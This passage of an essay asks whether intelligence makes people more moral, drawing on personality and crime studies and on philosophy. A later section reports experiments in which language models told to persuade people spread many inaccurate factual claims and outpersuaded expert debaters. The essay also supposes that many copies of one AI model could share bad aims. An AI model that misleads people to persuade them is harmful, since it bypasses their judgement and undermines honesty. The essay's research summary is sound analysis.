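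### Counting everyone

The cases show that high ability does not guarantee decency. They cannot show that able people are worse on average, because people remember the able villains and forget everyone else. Suppose, for illustration, that 4 per cent of ordinary people have bad aims but only 2 per cent of brilliant people do, and that a brilliant person has ten times the effect of an ordinary one, for good or ill.

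| Per 1,000 people | Ordinary | Brilliant | Brilliant, with greater power to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill-disposed people | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Harm done by each | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Total harm | 40 | 200 | 20,000 |
| Well-disposed people | 960 | 980 | 980 |
| Good done by each | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Total good | 960 | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| Good minus harm | 920 | 9,600 | −10,200 |

The brilliant people in the middle column are half as likely as ordinary people to be ill-disposed, yet they do five times as much harm in total. A history of everyone who did at least ten units of harm would include twenty brilliant people and no ordinary ones. Its readers might well conclude that brilliance makes people wicked, though here brilliant people are less likely to be ill-disposed. Personal acquaintance can mislead in the other direction. Someone who knew fifty of the brilliant people, picked at random, would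 have a 36 per cent chance ($0.98^{50}$) of knowing none who were ill-disposed.

It takes psychological data to determine whether intelligent people really behave better on average. But in the middle column, the villains' outsized harm is no reason to regret brilliance, because the well-disposed do 9,800 units of good, which leaves the brilliant group doing more than ten times as much net good as the ordinary one.

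The last column changes only the harm that each ill-disposed brilliant person can do, from 10 units to 1,000, and the verdict reverses. If that harm is $h$, the brilliant group does more net good than the ordinary group as long as

$$9{,}800 - 20h > 920,$$

which means as long as $h$ is below 444. Simply making people more powerful would not produce this reversal. If intelligence multiplied good and harm by the same amount, a group that did more good than harm would just do more net good as it became cleverer. The verdict changes only if harm grows much faster than good.

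There are reasons to think it sometimes does. Viruses and vaccines may be one such case, and the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that it is generally easier to harm people than to help them to the same degree. But well-meaning people run police forces and courts, and they use their own intelligence to stop villains. The historical cases also suggest that harm on a huge scale usually takes an organisation; Dönitz, for example, would have had a much smaller $h$ without a fleet, even with the same IQ.

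The numbers are greatly simplified. People don't divide neatly into the well-disposed and the ill-disposed, and the same work can do both good and harm. A chemist who finds a cheap way to make fertiliser may also have found a cheap way to make explosives. If a company runs a thousand copies of one AI model, the copies would tend to share the same faults. A 2 per cent risk could then mean a 2 per cent chance that all thousand are ill-disposed, rather than a near certainty that about twenty are. The expected harm is the same, but if all thousand are ill-disposed, there are no well-disposed copies to stop them.

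Suppose, in the same simplified example, that each ill-disposed brilliant person can do 1,000 units of harm, but that only eight people in the thousand are ill-disposed instead of twenty. The group then does 9,920 units of good and 8,000 of harm, so it comes out 1,920 ahead instead of 10,200 behind. Both groups are equally intelligent, so we couldn't use an intelligence test to find out which one we would rather live with. To show that we should judge moral qualities separately, we need only point to some able people with bad aims and enough power for their number to matter. To show that the world would be better with less intelligence, we would also have to add up the benefits, which a list of villains omits, and show that the harm exceeds them.

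## Do more intelligent people behave better?

Rafizadeh thinks that the cleverest people are among the kindest. Thompson (2025) agrees, writing in *Solace* that "the smarter someone is, the kinder they tend to be". He spent years advising the families of child prodigies and chaired a Mensa committee on gifted families. Others expect clever people to be colder and more calculating. Psychologists have tested both ideas with questionnaires about character, and Swedish researchers have used court records. "Intelligence" in these studies means general mental ability.

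Most of the results are correlations, which run from −1 to 1. If the correlation between intelligence and kindness were 0.1, the more intelligent of two people picked at random would be the kinder one about 53 times in 100, instead of the 50 expected by chance. That is too weak to be useful for judging a neighbour, though it could matter across a whole country. Psychologists often call 0.1 small, 0.2 medium and 0.3 large.

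### Are clever people more manipulative?

Psychologists call three unpleasant traits the "dark triad". Psychopathy combines a lack of remorse with impulsive and often criminal behaviour. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate people coldly, and narcissism is a sense of being superior to everyone else.

In *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection*, O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013) tested two opposite predictions about how intelligence relates to narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. The "evil genius" hypothesis is that more intelligent people are more exploitative, perhaps because they can escape the consequences. The "compensatory" hypothesis is that less intelligent people manipulate others because they can't get ahead by respectable means. They combined 48 samples totalling 10,313 people, nearly all from the United States or Canada. The average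 correlations between intelligence and the three traits were between −0.05 and 0.03, so the results supported neither hypothesis.

The main weakness is that most of these people rated themselves. A skilled manipulator has a reason to lie on a questionnaire, and a narcissist may sincerely give wrong answers. O'Boyle and colleagues also left out prisoners and psychiatric patients, so their samples probably contained few people with extreme traits.

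*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022) drew on 143 studies and included prisoners. Most of the studies of psychopathy used a checklist filled in by an assessor, which partly avoids the problem of self-rating. Psychopathy had a correlation of −0.075 with intelligence among 34,253 people. The correlations for Machiavellianism and narcissism were both about 0.02, came from far fewer people, and could easily be due to chance. The link with psychopathy came from its impulsive and criminal side. Superficial charm, grandiosity and the tendency to manipulate had no connection with intelligence.

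When Michels pooled the original scores of 966 people from seven studies, the correlation between intelligence and psychopathy was −0.32, much further from zero than the −0.075 in the main analysis. Most of the seven studies had separately found about −0.1, perhaps because each covered too narrow a range of people to show the full link. Michels gives more weight to the main analysis because it includes many more studies, which seems reasonable, but the true correlation could be further from zero than −0.075. Prison samples also miss psychopaths who are intelligent enough to stay out of prison.

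An earlier meta-analysis by de Ribera and colleagues, which Michels cites, also found a small negative link between intelligence and psychopathy. According to *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems*, this field is difficult partly because researchers have often confused psychopathy with related disorders, even though someone can have a long history of fights and arrests without being cold or remorseless.

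Studies of intelligence and character point in different directions, so a single one can mislead. The website Clearer Thinking tested 701 people and found that those with higher IQs tended to be less narcissistic (correlation −0.20) and less sadistic (−0.24), though no less Machiavellian. *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology* reports a correlation of −0.24 between intelligence and agreeableness, which means that the more intelligent people tended to be harder to get along with.

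### Are they more compassionate?

A person can have none of the dark traits without being especially kind, so Thompson's claim needs a separate test. The largest is in *Of Anchors & Sails* (2023), in which Stanek and Ones combined studies from 1925 to 2013. They divide agreeableness into compassion, which includes a willingness to spend effort on people outside one's family, and politeness, which means following the rules of considerate behaviour. Their article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, *Meta-analytic relations between personality and cognitive ability* (2023), reports the same meta-analyses, so it is not additional evidence.

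Stanek and Ones found a correlation of 0.26 between compassion and general mental ability, in 17 samples with 357,568 people. This appears to support Thompson, but more than 99 per cent of those people came from one sample, Project Talent, a survey of American high-school students that began in 1960. Stanek and Ones repeat their calculations without it in *Personality-Intelligence Relations Excluding Project Talent*, an appendix to the book.

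| Ability | Correlation with compassion, all samples | Without Project Talent |
|---|---|---|
| General mental ability | 0.26 (17 samples) | −0.01 (16 samples) |
| Induction (finding the rule behind a pattern) | 0.13 (40 samples) | −0.05 (39 samples) |
| Memory span | 0.21 (4 samples) | 0.08 (3 samples) |
| Originality and creativity | 0.19 (4 samples) | 0.05 (3 samples) |

The other 16 samples in the first row include only 3,021 people, too few to rule out a weak correlation in either direction. But a true correlation of 0.26 in the populations they cover is very unlikely, since Stanek and Ones put the plausible range for the average at −0.08 to 0.06. There is more data on fluid ability, or skill at solving unfamiliar problems, and its correlation with compassion was −0.07 across 42 samples with 41,967 people.

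Project Talent's huge sample shows very precisely how one group of teenagers filled in one set of questions, but it doesn't rule out a bias in their answers. If brighter students were simply better at spotting the answer a kind person would give, testing another 300,000 of them would produce the same error. The survey may have picked up something real that the smaller studies missed, but until another large study finds it too, the evidence that brighter people are more compassionate depends almost entirely on Project Talent.

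The other parts of agreeableness offer Thompson little support. When data from Project Talent are excluded, general mental ability has a correlation of −0.01 with agreeableness as a whole (375 samples, 329,621 people) and of zero with politeness. Stanek and Ones found that people who were better at some kinds of reasoning were slightly less manipulative (0.13). But more intelligent people were also slightly less modest (−0.13), and people better at reasoning with numbers were less polite (−0.16).

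These figures are much lower than the 0.53 that Landy and colleagues found when people rated the morality and competence of others they knew. Some of the gap could be due to bad questionnaires, and some to people's tendency to think less of a wrongdoer's abilities.

### What about the most gifted children?

Thompson's claim is mainly about people with IQs of 160 or more, roughly one person in 10,000, and something may change at that level. His evidence comes from a century of research on gifted children. Lewis Terman followed more than 1,500 children from about the top 1 per cent. In tests of trustworthiness and moral stability, his nine-year-olds typically did as well as ordinary fourteen-year-olds, and as adults they had low crime rates. Leta Hollingworth, who studied children with even higher IQs, described them as unusually truthful and compassionate.

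The comparison with fourteen-year-olds shows that these children developed early, but not that they ended up better than everyone else. A boy who is unusually tall at nine may be of average height at twenty. The low crime rates are better evidence, because they concern what people did as adults. But children picked out as gifted often have attentive parents and good schools, and Thompson offers no comparison with less gifted children from similar homes.

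He also relies on Miraca Gross, who gave exceptionally gifted children the Defining Issues Test, in which they read moral dilemmas and judge which considerations matter most in deciding what to do. Two of her subjects, with IQs of 170 and 163, scored 50 and 48, compared with averages of 44.1 for university students and 28.7 for high-school students. This is good evidence that very bright children can reason about ethics at an adult level. But the test measures moral competence, and nobody taking it has to give anything up. A child who can explain why it is wrong to let a friend take the blame may still keep quiet about a window he broke himself.

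Thompson discusses an exception, Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who had an IQ of 167. He blames trauma, because doctors kept Kaczynski in hospital isolation for a week when he was nine months old. That may or may not be right, but if a bad early experience can explain why one brilliant man became a murderer, good early experiences might explain why so many other gifted children turned out well, which Thompson attributes to their intelligence.

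Other research on giftedness has not found a distinctively moral personality. *Is There a "Gifted Personality"?* reviews earlier findings and lists only two broad traits reliably linked to giftedness, and agreeableness is not one of them. Gifted people tend to be more open to new ideas and experiences, and somewhat less prone to anxiety and low mood.

### Crime

Intelligence is more clearly linked to violent crime than to compassion. In *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* (2012), Frisell, Pawitan and Långström studied 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975. Military service was compulsory, so nearly every man took an intelligence test at about 18. They matched the scores, on a scale from one to nine, with convictions for violent crime up to 2009.

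Among the full brothers in the study, 6.6 per cent had at least one such conviction. Those men scored 3.9 on average, against 5.2 for the others. More than a fifth of the men with a conviction probably scored above the average for men without one, but conviction rates fell at every step up the scale.

Frisell and colleagues described the pattern with a probit model, which has the form

$$P(\text{conviction}) = \Phi(a + b\,x).$$

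Here $x$ is the man's test score, and $\Phi$ uses the bell curve to turn the number in brackets into a probability. The value of $b$ was −0.19, and the minus sign means the risk falls as the score rises. Suppose a man has a 6.6 per cent risk and his score changes by two points, equivalent to about 15 IQ points.

| Source of the estimate | Two points lower | Starting point | Two points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
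| Unrelated men ($b = -0.19$) | 13.0% | 6.6% | 3.0% |
| Full brothers ($b = -0.10$) | 9.6% | 6.6% | 4.4% |

The second row matters because clever boys tend to grow up in different homes from less clever ones. If poverty both lowers test scores and leads to violence, then test scores and violence will go together even if neither affects the other. When Frisell and colleagues adjusted for family income, single mothers and the size of the town, $b$ changed only from −0.19 to −0.18. But a census records very little of what happens in a home, so they also compared brothers, who have the same parents and mostly the same childhood.

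Among half-brothers who grew up apart, $b$ was −0.16, compared with −0.13 for half-brothers who grew up together and −0.10 for full brothers. So the more of their background two brothers shared, the less the difference in their scores predicted which one would have a conviction.

It would be wrong to conclude that family background explains almost half of the link, because some of the drop comes from errors in the test. Suppose a man scores a point too low because he slept badly. His brother's score won't contain the same mistake. Comparing brothers removes much of the real variation in ability, since brothers tend to be similar, but it leaves all of these accidents in, so they make up a larger share of what remains. If the test has reliability $r$ and brothers' scores have a correlation of $s$, the value we should expect with no influence from family background is

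$$b_{\text{brothers}} = \frac{b}{r}\cdot\frac{r-s}{1-s}.$$

Full brothers' scores correlated at 0.49, and Frisell and colleagues thought the scores' reliability was probably between 0.8 and 0.9. If family background explained none of the link, these figures would give an expected value between −0.14 and −0.17. The actual value of −0.10 is closer to zero, so family background explains some of the link, though probably less than half.

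Income itself may not be the important part of that background. *No causal associations between childhood family income and subsequent psychiatric disorders*, a study of more than 650,000 people in Finland, found that each extra $15,000 of family income went with a 23 per cent lower risk of arrest for violent crime. The difference disappeared between siblings who had grown up with different family incomes. Frisell and colleagues suggest that parenting might matter, but they had no data to test this. Comparing brothers also cannot rule out the influence of traits on which they differ, such as impulsiveness. An impulsive boy might do worse on tests and get into more fights, without his low score causing the fights.

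### Are clever criminals just harder to catch?

A violent crime leads to a conviction only if someone reports it, the police find the offender and a court believes the evidence. Frisell and colleagues think less able offenders are probably easier to identify, less deceptive under questioning and worse at defending themselves in court. If so, part of the link between lower intelligence and convictions for violence arises because less able offenders are more likely to be caught and convicted.

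If differences in detection explained the whole fall in risk in the first row of the table, from 6.6 to 3.0 per cent, more able men would have to be convicted less than half as often as less able men who were just as violent. On the brothers' figures, they would have to be convicted about a third less often. That doesn't seem impossible for threats and minor assaults, where the victim may be the only witness, but it is harder to believe for murder. Earlier researchers also found much the same link with intelligence when they asked people to report their own offences, which would be surprising if the whole effect came from detection. But people may lie about their offences, and more intelligent people may do it better.

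The study is also limited to violent crime. Frisell and colleagues counted offences such as assault, robbery, threats, arson and homicide, but not sexual offences or fraud. A finance director who falsified her firm's accounts could ruin hundreds of people without appearing in these figures, even if a court convicted her. People who do well on tests can more easily become finance directors and so have the chance to commit that crime. We therefore can't assume that the pattern for violent crime also holds for fraud.

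The study also provides little evidence about Thompson's one in 10,000. Only about 70 of the 700,514 men would belong to that group, and the top score on the nine-point scale doesn't separate them from the rest of roughly the best 4 per cent.

### Prudence and goodness

Even if the crime figures are accurate and intelligence does make men less violent, it doesn't follow that intelligence makes them better people. A man might leave others alone because he cares about not hurting them, or out of prudence, which is looking after his own long-term interests. A prudent man may leave a stranger's wallet on the table only because he might get caught.

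Able people often have more to lose by behaving badly. Suppose two equally selfish men each have a chance to steal £1,000, with a 10 per cent risk of getting caught. A conviction would cost the first man £5,000 in lost wages and the second, who has a much better job, £50,000. On average, the theft would cost the first man £500 and the second £5,000, so only the first steals. The second man has the cleaner record only because he would lose more if convicted, and both would steal if neither could get caught.

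Cooperation works in a similar way. Two farmers, for example, can help each other at harvest. If both help, each gains 3. If neither helps, each gains 1. If only one helps, he gains nothing and the neighbour who cheated him gains 5. If they will never meet again, a selfish farmer does better by not helping, whatever the other does.

Now suppose that there is a probability $d$ of another harvest together each year, and that a farmer who has been cheated never helps again. Cooperating is worth at least as much as cheating if

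$$\frac{3}{1-d} \ge 5 + \frac{d}{1-d},$$

which works out as $d \ge 0.5$. The left side is the total from helping each other for as long as the arrangement lasts. The right side is one big gain from cheating, followed by the poor harvests of two neighbours who no longer cooperate. When another harvest is likely enough, a completely selfish farmer should help, provided that he can see far enough ahead to realise it.

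Foresight therefore makes selfish people cooperate more when they will meet again, but gives them no reason to cooperate when they won't. Clever people might seem nicer than average in lasting relationships and nastier than average with strangers they will never see again, even if they are just as selfish as everyone else. Foresight might also help explain Dwarkesh's point that smarter societies cooperate better, because much ordinary business is between people who expect to deal with each other again.

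Stanek and Ones explain their results partly by what each trait does for the person who has it. They suggest that compassion builds goodwill that people can draw on later, and that very able people may have less need of politeness to get what they want. These are guesses, but they fit the distinction between prudence and goodness. Someone who is polite because he needs others' help may stop when he no longer needs it.

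To distinguish prudence from kindness or honesty, researchers would need to observe the same people twice, once when cheating could harm their later interests and once when nobody could find out. If the abler people behaved better only in the first case, they would be more prudent. If they also behaved better in the second, that would be evidence that they were kinder or more honest. Court records can't separate these explanations, because people who break the law risk being caught. Questionnaires have a similar problem, because they ask people how they usually behave, and most people are usually where others can see them.

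For many purposes, it doesn't matter whether people behave well out of kindness or prudence. A man is equally safe from mugging whether his neighbours are kind or merely careful, and a society of prudent people would be fairly pleasant to live in. But prudence protects other people only while harming them is bad for one's career, and under the Nazis it wasn't bad for the careers of officials like Josef Bühler.

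This affects the made-up comparison between brilliant and ordinary people, which assumed that 2 per cent of brilliant people and 4 per cent of everyone else had bad aims. The Swedish figures for unrelated men show a gap of about that size, but they do not justify the assumption, because they record violence by men who could be punished for it. The personality studies also give little reason to think that brilliant people have better aims. If 4 per cent of both groups have bad aims, the brilliant group still does more net good than the ordinary one, but only if each of its members with bad aims does less than 217 units of harm. Under the original assumption, the limit was 444. The higher limit would be safe to use only if people kept behaving prudently after they became too powerful to punish.

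## Does intelligence help people and machines to manipulate?

The argument from brilliant villains depends on the assumption that ability makes people with bad aims do more harm. The near-zero correlations between intelligence and Machiavellianism don't test this assumption, because a clever manipulator might still do far more damage than a dull one. He might read his victims better, find better excuses for his actions, or know enough about right and wrong to seem decent.

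### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuading people means changing what they think or do by communicating with them. Manipulation changes their minds by bypassing their judgement instead of informing it, for example by lying or by exploiting a fear unrelated to the choice. A shopkeeper persuades a customer if he shows her that the cheaper bicycle has better brakes, but manipulates her if he falsely tells her that another buyer is on his way.

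Psychologists sometimes define manipulation by motive instead. *Validation of the Management of Emotions in Others Scale-Short Form* describes emotional manipulation as influencing other people's feelings and behaviour in one's own interests. That fits most of the ugly cases, but the method seems a better test than the motive. An honest shopkeeper also acts in his own interests when he tries to make a sale, and a doctor who uses someone else's X-ray to frighten a patient into giving up cigarettes is manipulating the patient, even though he does it for the patient's good.

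Being able to manipulate people is also different from wanting to. A hostage negotiator and a con man both need to know what will calm a frightened person, so we could not tell them apart by testing that skill.

### Reading other people

Emotional intelligence is a set of skills in recognising and managing one's own and other people's emotions. Côté and colleagues (2011) studied one of these skills, knowing how to regulate emotions. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Yin and Yang of Emotional Intelligence* describes their first experiment, in which volunteers played a group game that tested how kindly they treated each other. People with a strong moral identity, who see being moral as central to who they are, behaved more kindly. The difference was larger among people who knew more about regulating emotions.

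In a second study, more Machiavellian people treated others worse, and again the difference was larger among those with more emotional knowledge. *Putting 'Emotional Intelligences' in Their Place* concludes that personality explained whether people's behaviour was helpful or harmful, while ability affected how much of it they did.

Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one thing depends on the level of another. We can write it as

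$$\text{harm} = a + bM + cK + d\,(M \times K),$$

where $M$ is how far a person's Machiavellianism is above or below average and $K$ is emotional knowledge. One extra point of knowledge changes the harm by $c + dM$. Suppose, to make up some numbers, that $c$ is 0, $d$ is 2 and we count nasty acts per year. The extra point then adds two nasty acts for someone one point above average in Machiavellianism and removes two for someone one point below. Across the whole population the effects cancel out, so a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that emotional knowledge had nothing to do with harm.

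These studies support the view that ability serves whatever aims a person already has. Davis and Nichols (2016) reviewed the literature in *Does Emotional Intelligence have a "Dark" Side?* and similarly found that the bad effects of emotional intelligence were often indirect and seemed to depend on what the person was already like. But the studies did not randomly assign people to have more emotional knowledge, so other differences between people might explain the results. Emotional knowledge also differs from general mental ability, and a high IQ may not help a manipulator in the same way.

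Skilled manipulators may also be fairly unusual. *The Dark Side of Emotion Recognition* cites many studies in which people with more of the dark traits did worse at recognising emotions, for instance from facial expressions. Côté's results suggest what happens when someone has both the skill and bad aims, but not how common such people are.

Temperament matters too. *Putting ‘Emotional Intelligences’ in Their Place* reports that, among people with high emotional ability, calm people did best at a presentation task and anxious people were only average. This fits Kant's claim that composure makes a villain more dangerous, although the task didn't test manipulation.

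### Reasoning towards the answer you want

A finance director who forges her firm's accounts may tell herself that she is only reporting next year's profits early. If intelligent people are especially good at finding such arguments for what they already want to believe, greater intelligence could make them harder to correct. In politics, this idea is called motivated numeracy, where numeracy means skill at using numbers and a readiness to think them through.

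Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested the idea on 1,111 American adults with a deliberately tricky table. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives an example, with invented figures:

| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

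In the table, crime fell in 25 per cent of the cities with gun control and in only 16 per cent of the others, which is evidence for gun control. But many people see that 223 is the biggest number and conclude that gun control increases crime.

In Kahan's experiment, some people saw a table like this about a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and others saw one about a skin cream. The researchers could make either answer correct by switching the column headings. More numerate people did much better than others on the skin cream table. On the handgun table, answers divided along political lines, and the division was widest among the most numerate.

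Kahan and colleagues explain this by what people stand to lose. One voter's opinion about gun control has almost no effect on crime, but she could lose her friends' trust, and perhaps even work, by disagreeing with them. She therefore has an incentive to use her reasoning skills to defend her friends' view.

Later attempts to replicate the result have mostly failed. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment under a plan made public in advance and did not confirm the central finding, though some later researchers class its results as mixed. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) counts one successful replication, in Australia, six failures and three mixed results.

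Kahan and a colleague had replied that the failed replications might have used unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people from a panel chosen to represent the American population, and one of the original researchers confirmed that the panel was suitable. They used the original numbers and five topics, including gun control, immigration and taxes. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. But more numerate people did better by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited their politics.

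For gun control alone, the less numerate showed the larger bias instead. They were 19 points more likely to be right when the answer suited them, compared with 2 points for the more numerate, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. So people do reason in favour of their own side, but there is little evidence that being good with numbers makes them do it more. It didn't remove the bias either, since the overall bias was about as large among the most numerate.

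People in the motivated numeracy experiments were reading a table about crime, and had done nothing wrong and had no money at stake. Cleverer people may be better at excusing their own misconduct, but these experiments are not good evidence that they are. They could also be better at inventing excuses for other people to believe, just as a barrister can argue well for a client she privately thinks is guilty.

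### Knowing without caring

Someone who understood morality perfectly but didn't care about it would have moral competence without moral motivation. Psychopathic offenders are the obvious people to study for this combination. Researchers often give them moral dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five.

*High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* lists three studies in which psychopathic people were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, and four, including one by Cima and colleagues (2010), that found no effect of psychopathy on such decisions. A later meta-analysis, cited in *Rational, emotional, or both?*, found only a small link between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgements, which is surprising given how differently psychopathic people often behave.

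But trolley dilemmas are a poor test of whether someone knows right from wrong, because thoughtful people disagree about the answers. Simpler questions may be a better test. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes an influential study in which psychiatric patients legally classified as having psychopathic disorder struggled to tell moral wrongs, such as hitting a classmate, from breaches of convention, such as talking out of turn in class.

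*Beyond Trolleyology* describes an attempt to separate knowing society's rules from accepting them. Researchers asked some American online workers whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others whether society would. If psychopathic people differed from others only in not knowing the rules, psychopathy should have affected both sets of answers equally. The results suggested that psychopathic people differed both in what they thought the rules were and in whether they accepted them.

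These studies suggest that psychopathic people know most of what others know about right and wrong, with some gaps. Even an offender who gives conventional answers only to impress the examiner must know what those answers are. The same knowledge could help him to manipulate people, because someone who knows what others would find outrageous also knows what to hide. Psychopathic people therefore show that moral knowledge does not guarantee decency. But they are on average slightly less intelligent than others, so they tell us little about what high intelligence adds.

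### What makes an AI system persuasive?

It is hard to vary people's ability and keep everything else the same, but researchers can come much closer to this with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers told each model which side to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement out of 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

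Larger models were more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing used for a model's initial training was associated with an extra 1.6 points of opinion change. Size is only a rough guide to capability, but this is some evidence that more capable systems persuade better. Later training could matter more, though. Two versions of GPT-4o that were about the same size and differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in opinion change.

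The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least twelve draft replies would change a person's mind most, and then sent that reply. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. Someone with a small model and a strong wish to persuade could therefore match the persuasiveness of a much bigger system, and the small model's general capability score would not show this.

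Giving models information about a person's views or background added only 0.4 points of change on average. Simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible produced 8.3 points. Instructing them to appeal to the person's moral values worked worse than that, and instructing them to give plenty of facts and evidence worked best, producing 10.6 points.

Many of the factual claims that the models used to persuade people were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and rated 81 per cent accurate. When they told the newer version of GPT-4o to focus on facts, it became more persuasive, but only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent.

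The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it didn't become significantly more persuasive. But this was a weak test of lying, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against people. Participants typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI system. The table gives the average change in opinion, in points out of 100, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

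| Human persuaders | Change they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

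Much of the AI's lead came from its speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

Producing 37 relevant claims in 15 minutes is a kind of intelligence on Legg and Hutter's definition, since it helps to achieve a goal, but it is different from arguing more cleverly. The coached debaters did as well as the slowed-down AI, although they made only about five claims per conversation (estimated from how much coaching increased the number) and the AI made twelve. So the number of claims can't be the whole explanation either.

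The AI was also better at persuading people to donate money. In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. Among people contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The participants were also paid volunteers typing to strangers, and might have responded differently to a friend or to someone they could see.

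### Persuading without caring about the truth

The people in these conversations were very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with people's feeling that the partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. The 2025 experiment gives little reason to think a persuader gains by lying, but the newer results suggest he doesn't lose much by it either. If so, the audience gives him little reason to be honest, and whether he tells the truth depends on how much he cares about honesty or on who is checking.

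It is harder to say whether the models were manipulating anyone. If their claims were true and relevant, they were persuading people, however fast they wrote. If the claims were false, they misled people, but that isn't always manipulation. A salesman who repeats a false figure he believes is only mistaken. A salesman who never checks his figures because wrong ones sell just as well comes much closer to manipulating his customers. So does a company that releases a model it trained to be persuasive, knowing that the training made it less accurate. We can judge the company this way without deciding whether the model has intentions.

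All these experiments measured how well models persuade when told to. They did not test whether a model would try to persuade anyone unprompted, or lie under pressure. A con man who isn't persuasive normally has to hire people who are, and they might refuse or report him. With a persuasive model, he could do without them, unless the model refused to help. A charity with no money for canvassers could use one too. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the companies that build the models could gain influence over both users by deciding which positions a model will argue for.

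## Could a perfectly rational mind be wicked?

A successful con man seems to reason well in the service of bad aims. Some philosophers think his reasoning must be flawed, because bad aims are themselves a kind of mistake, and a mind that never made mistakes would be good. Others think reasoning only helps people get what they already want. Personality questionnaires and court records can't settle this dispute, because they describe ordinary people, who all make mistakes. If bad aims are mistakes, enough intelligence would lead to goodness, and a single measure might work for both.

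### Wrongdoing as a mistake in measurement

In Plato's *Protagoras*, which W. R. M. Lamb translated in 1924, Socrates argues that nobody does wrong knowingly. Most people, he says, treat knowledge like a slave, because they think that passion, pleasure or fear can overrule it. They would say, for instance, that a man knows he should stop drinking but has another glass anyway. On Socrates' account, the man doesn't really know. Tonight's pleasure looks large to him because it is near, and tomorrow's headache looks small because it is far off. He lacks a skill of measurement that would correct for distance. The argument has four steps:

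1. Everyone wants the best life they can have.
2. People therefore choose whatever looks best to them at the time.
3. So anyone who chooses the worse option has misjudged it.
4. Someone who measured perfectly would never choose the worse option.

Many people doubt the second step, since some drinkers pour a drink even though they say they will regret it. But even if every step is true, the conclusion is only about the chooser's own life. A perfect measurer would be prudent, but he might still rob someone if he was certain of getting away with it. To rule that out, Socrates needs a further premise, that wronging other people always makes one's own life worse. Plato defends this at length in other dialogues, but it is much less obvious than the claim that a hangover is bad for the drinker.

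Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, separates cleverness from practical wisdom. Cleverness is the ability to hit whatever target you have chosen. It deserves praise if the target is noble. If the target is bad, one translator calls it "mere smartness", and another translation has "ruthless". Practical wisdom requires cleverness, but it also requires a true view of what is worth aiming at. Aristotle thinks wickedness distorts this view, so he concludes that only good people can be practically wise.

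So Aristotle could accept that brilliant villains exist, provided we called them clever, not wise. He doesn't suggest that more cleverness would cure them, because he thinks people need a good character before they can see which ends are worth pursuing. If a finance director cares more about money than honesty, becoming cleverer would only help her reason more efficiently from the same false starting point. She might also complain that Aristotle gives her no reason to change, since he says only good people can see where she has gone wrong. Kant and the American philosopher Alan Gewirth both looked for an argument that she would have to accept no matter what she wanted.

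### Duty from reason alone

Kant did not expect cleverness to make people good, as his cold-blooded villain shows, but he thought that reason itself, properly applied to action, requires us to act only on principles that we could want everyone to follow. One of his examples of someone breaking this requirement is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he can't.

1. Anyone who acts for a reason acts on a principle. The borrower's principle is to make false promises whenever he needs money.
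2. If this gives him a good reason, it gives one to anybody in the same position.
3. So he must be able to want everyone in that position to act as he does.
4. But if they all did, lenders would stop believing such promises, and his own would get him nothing.
5. So he can't rationally act on his principle.

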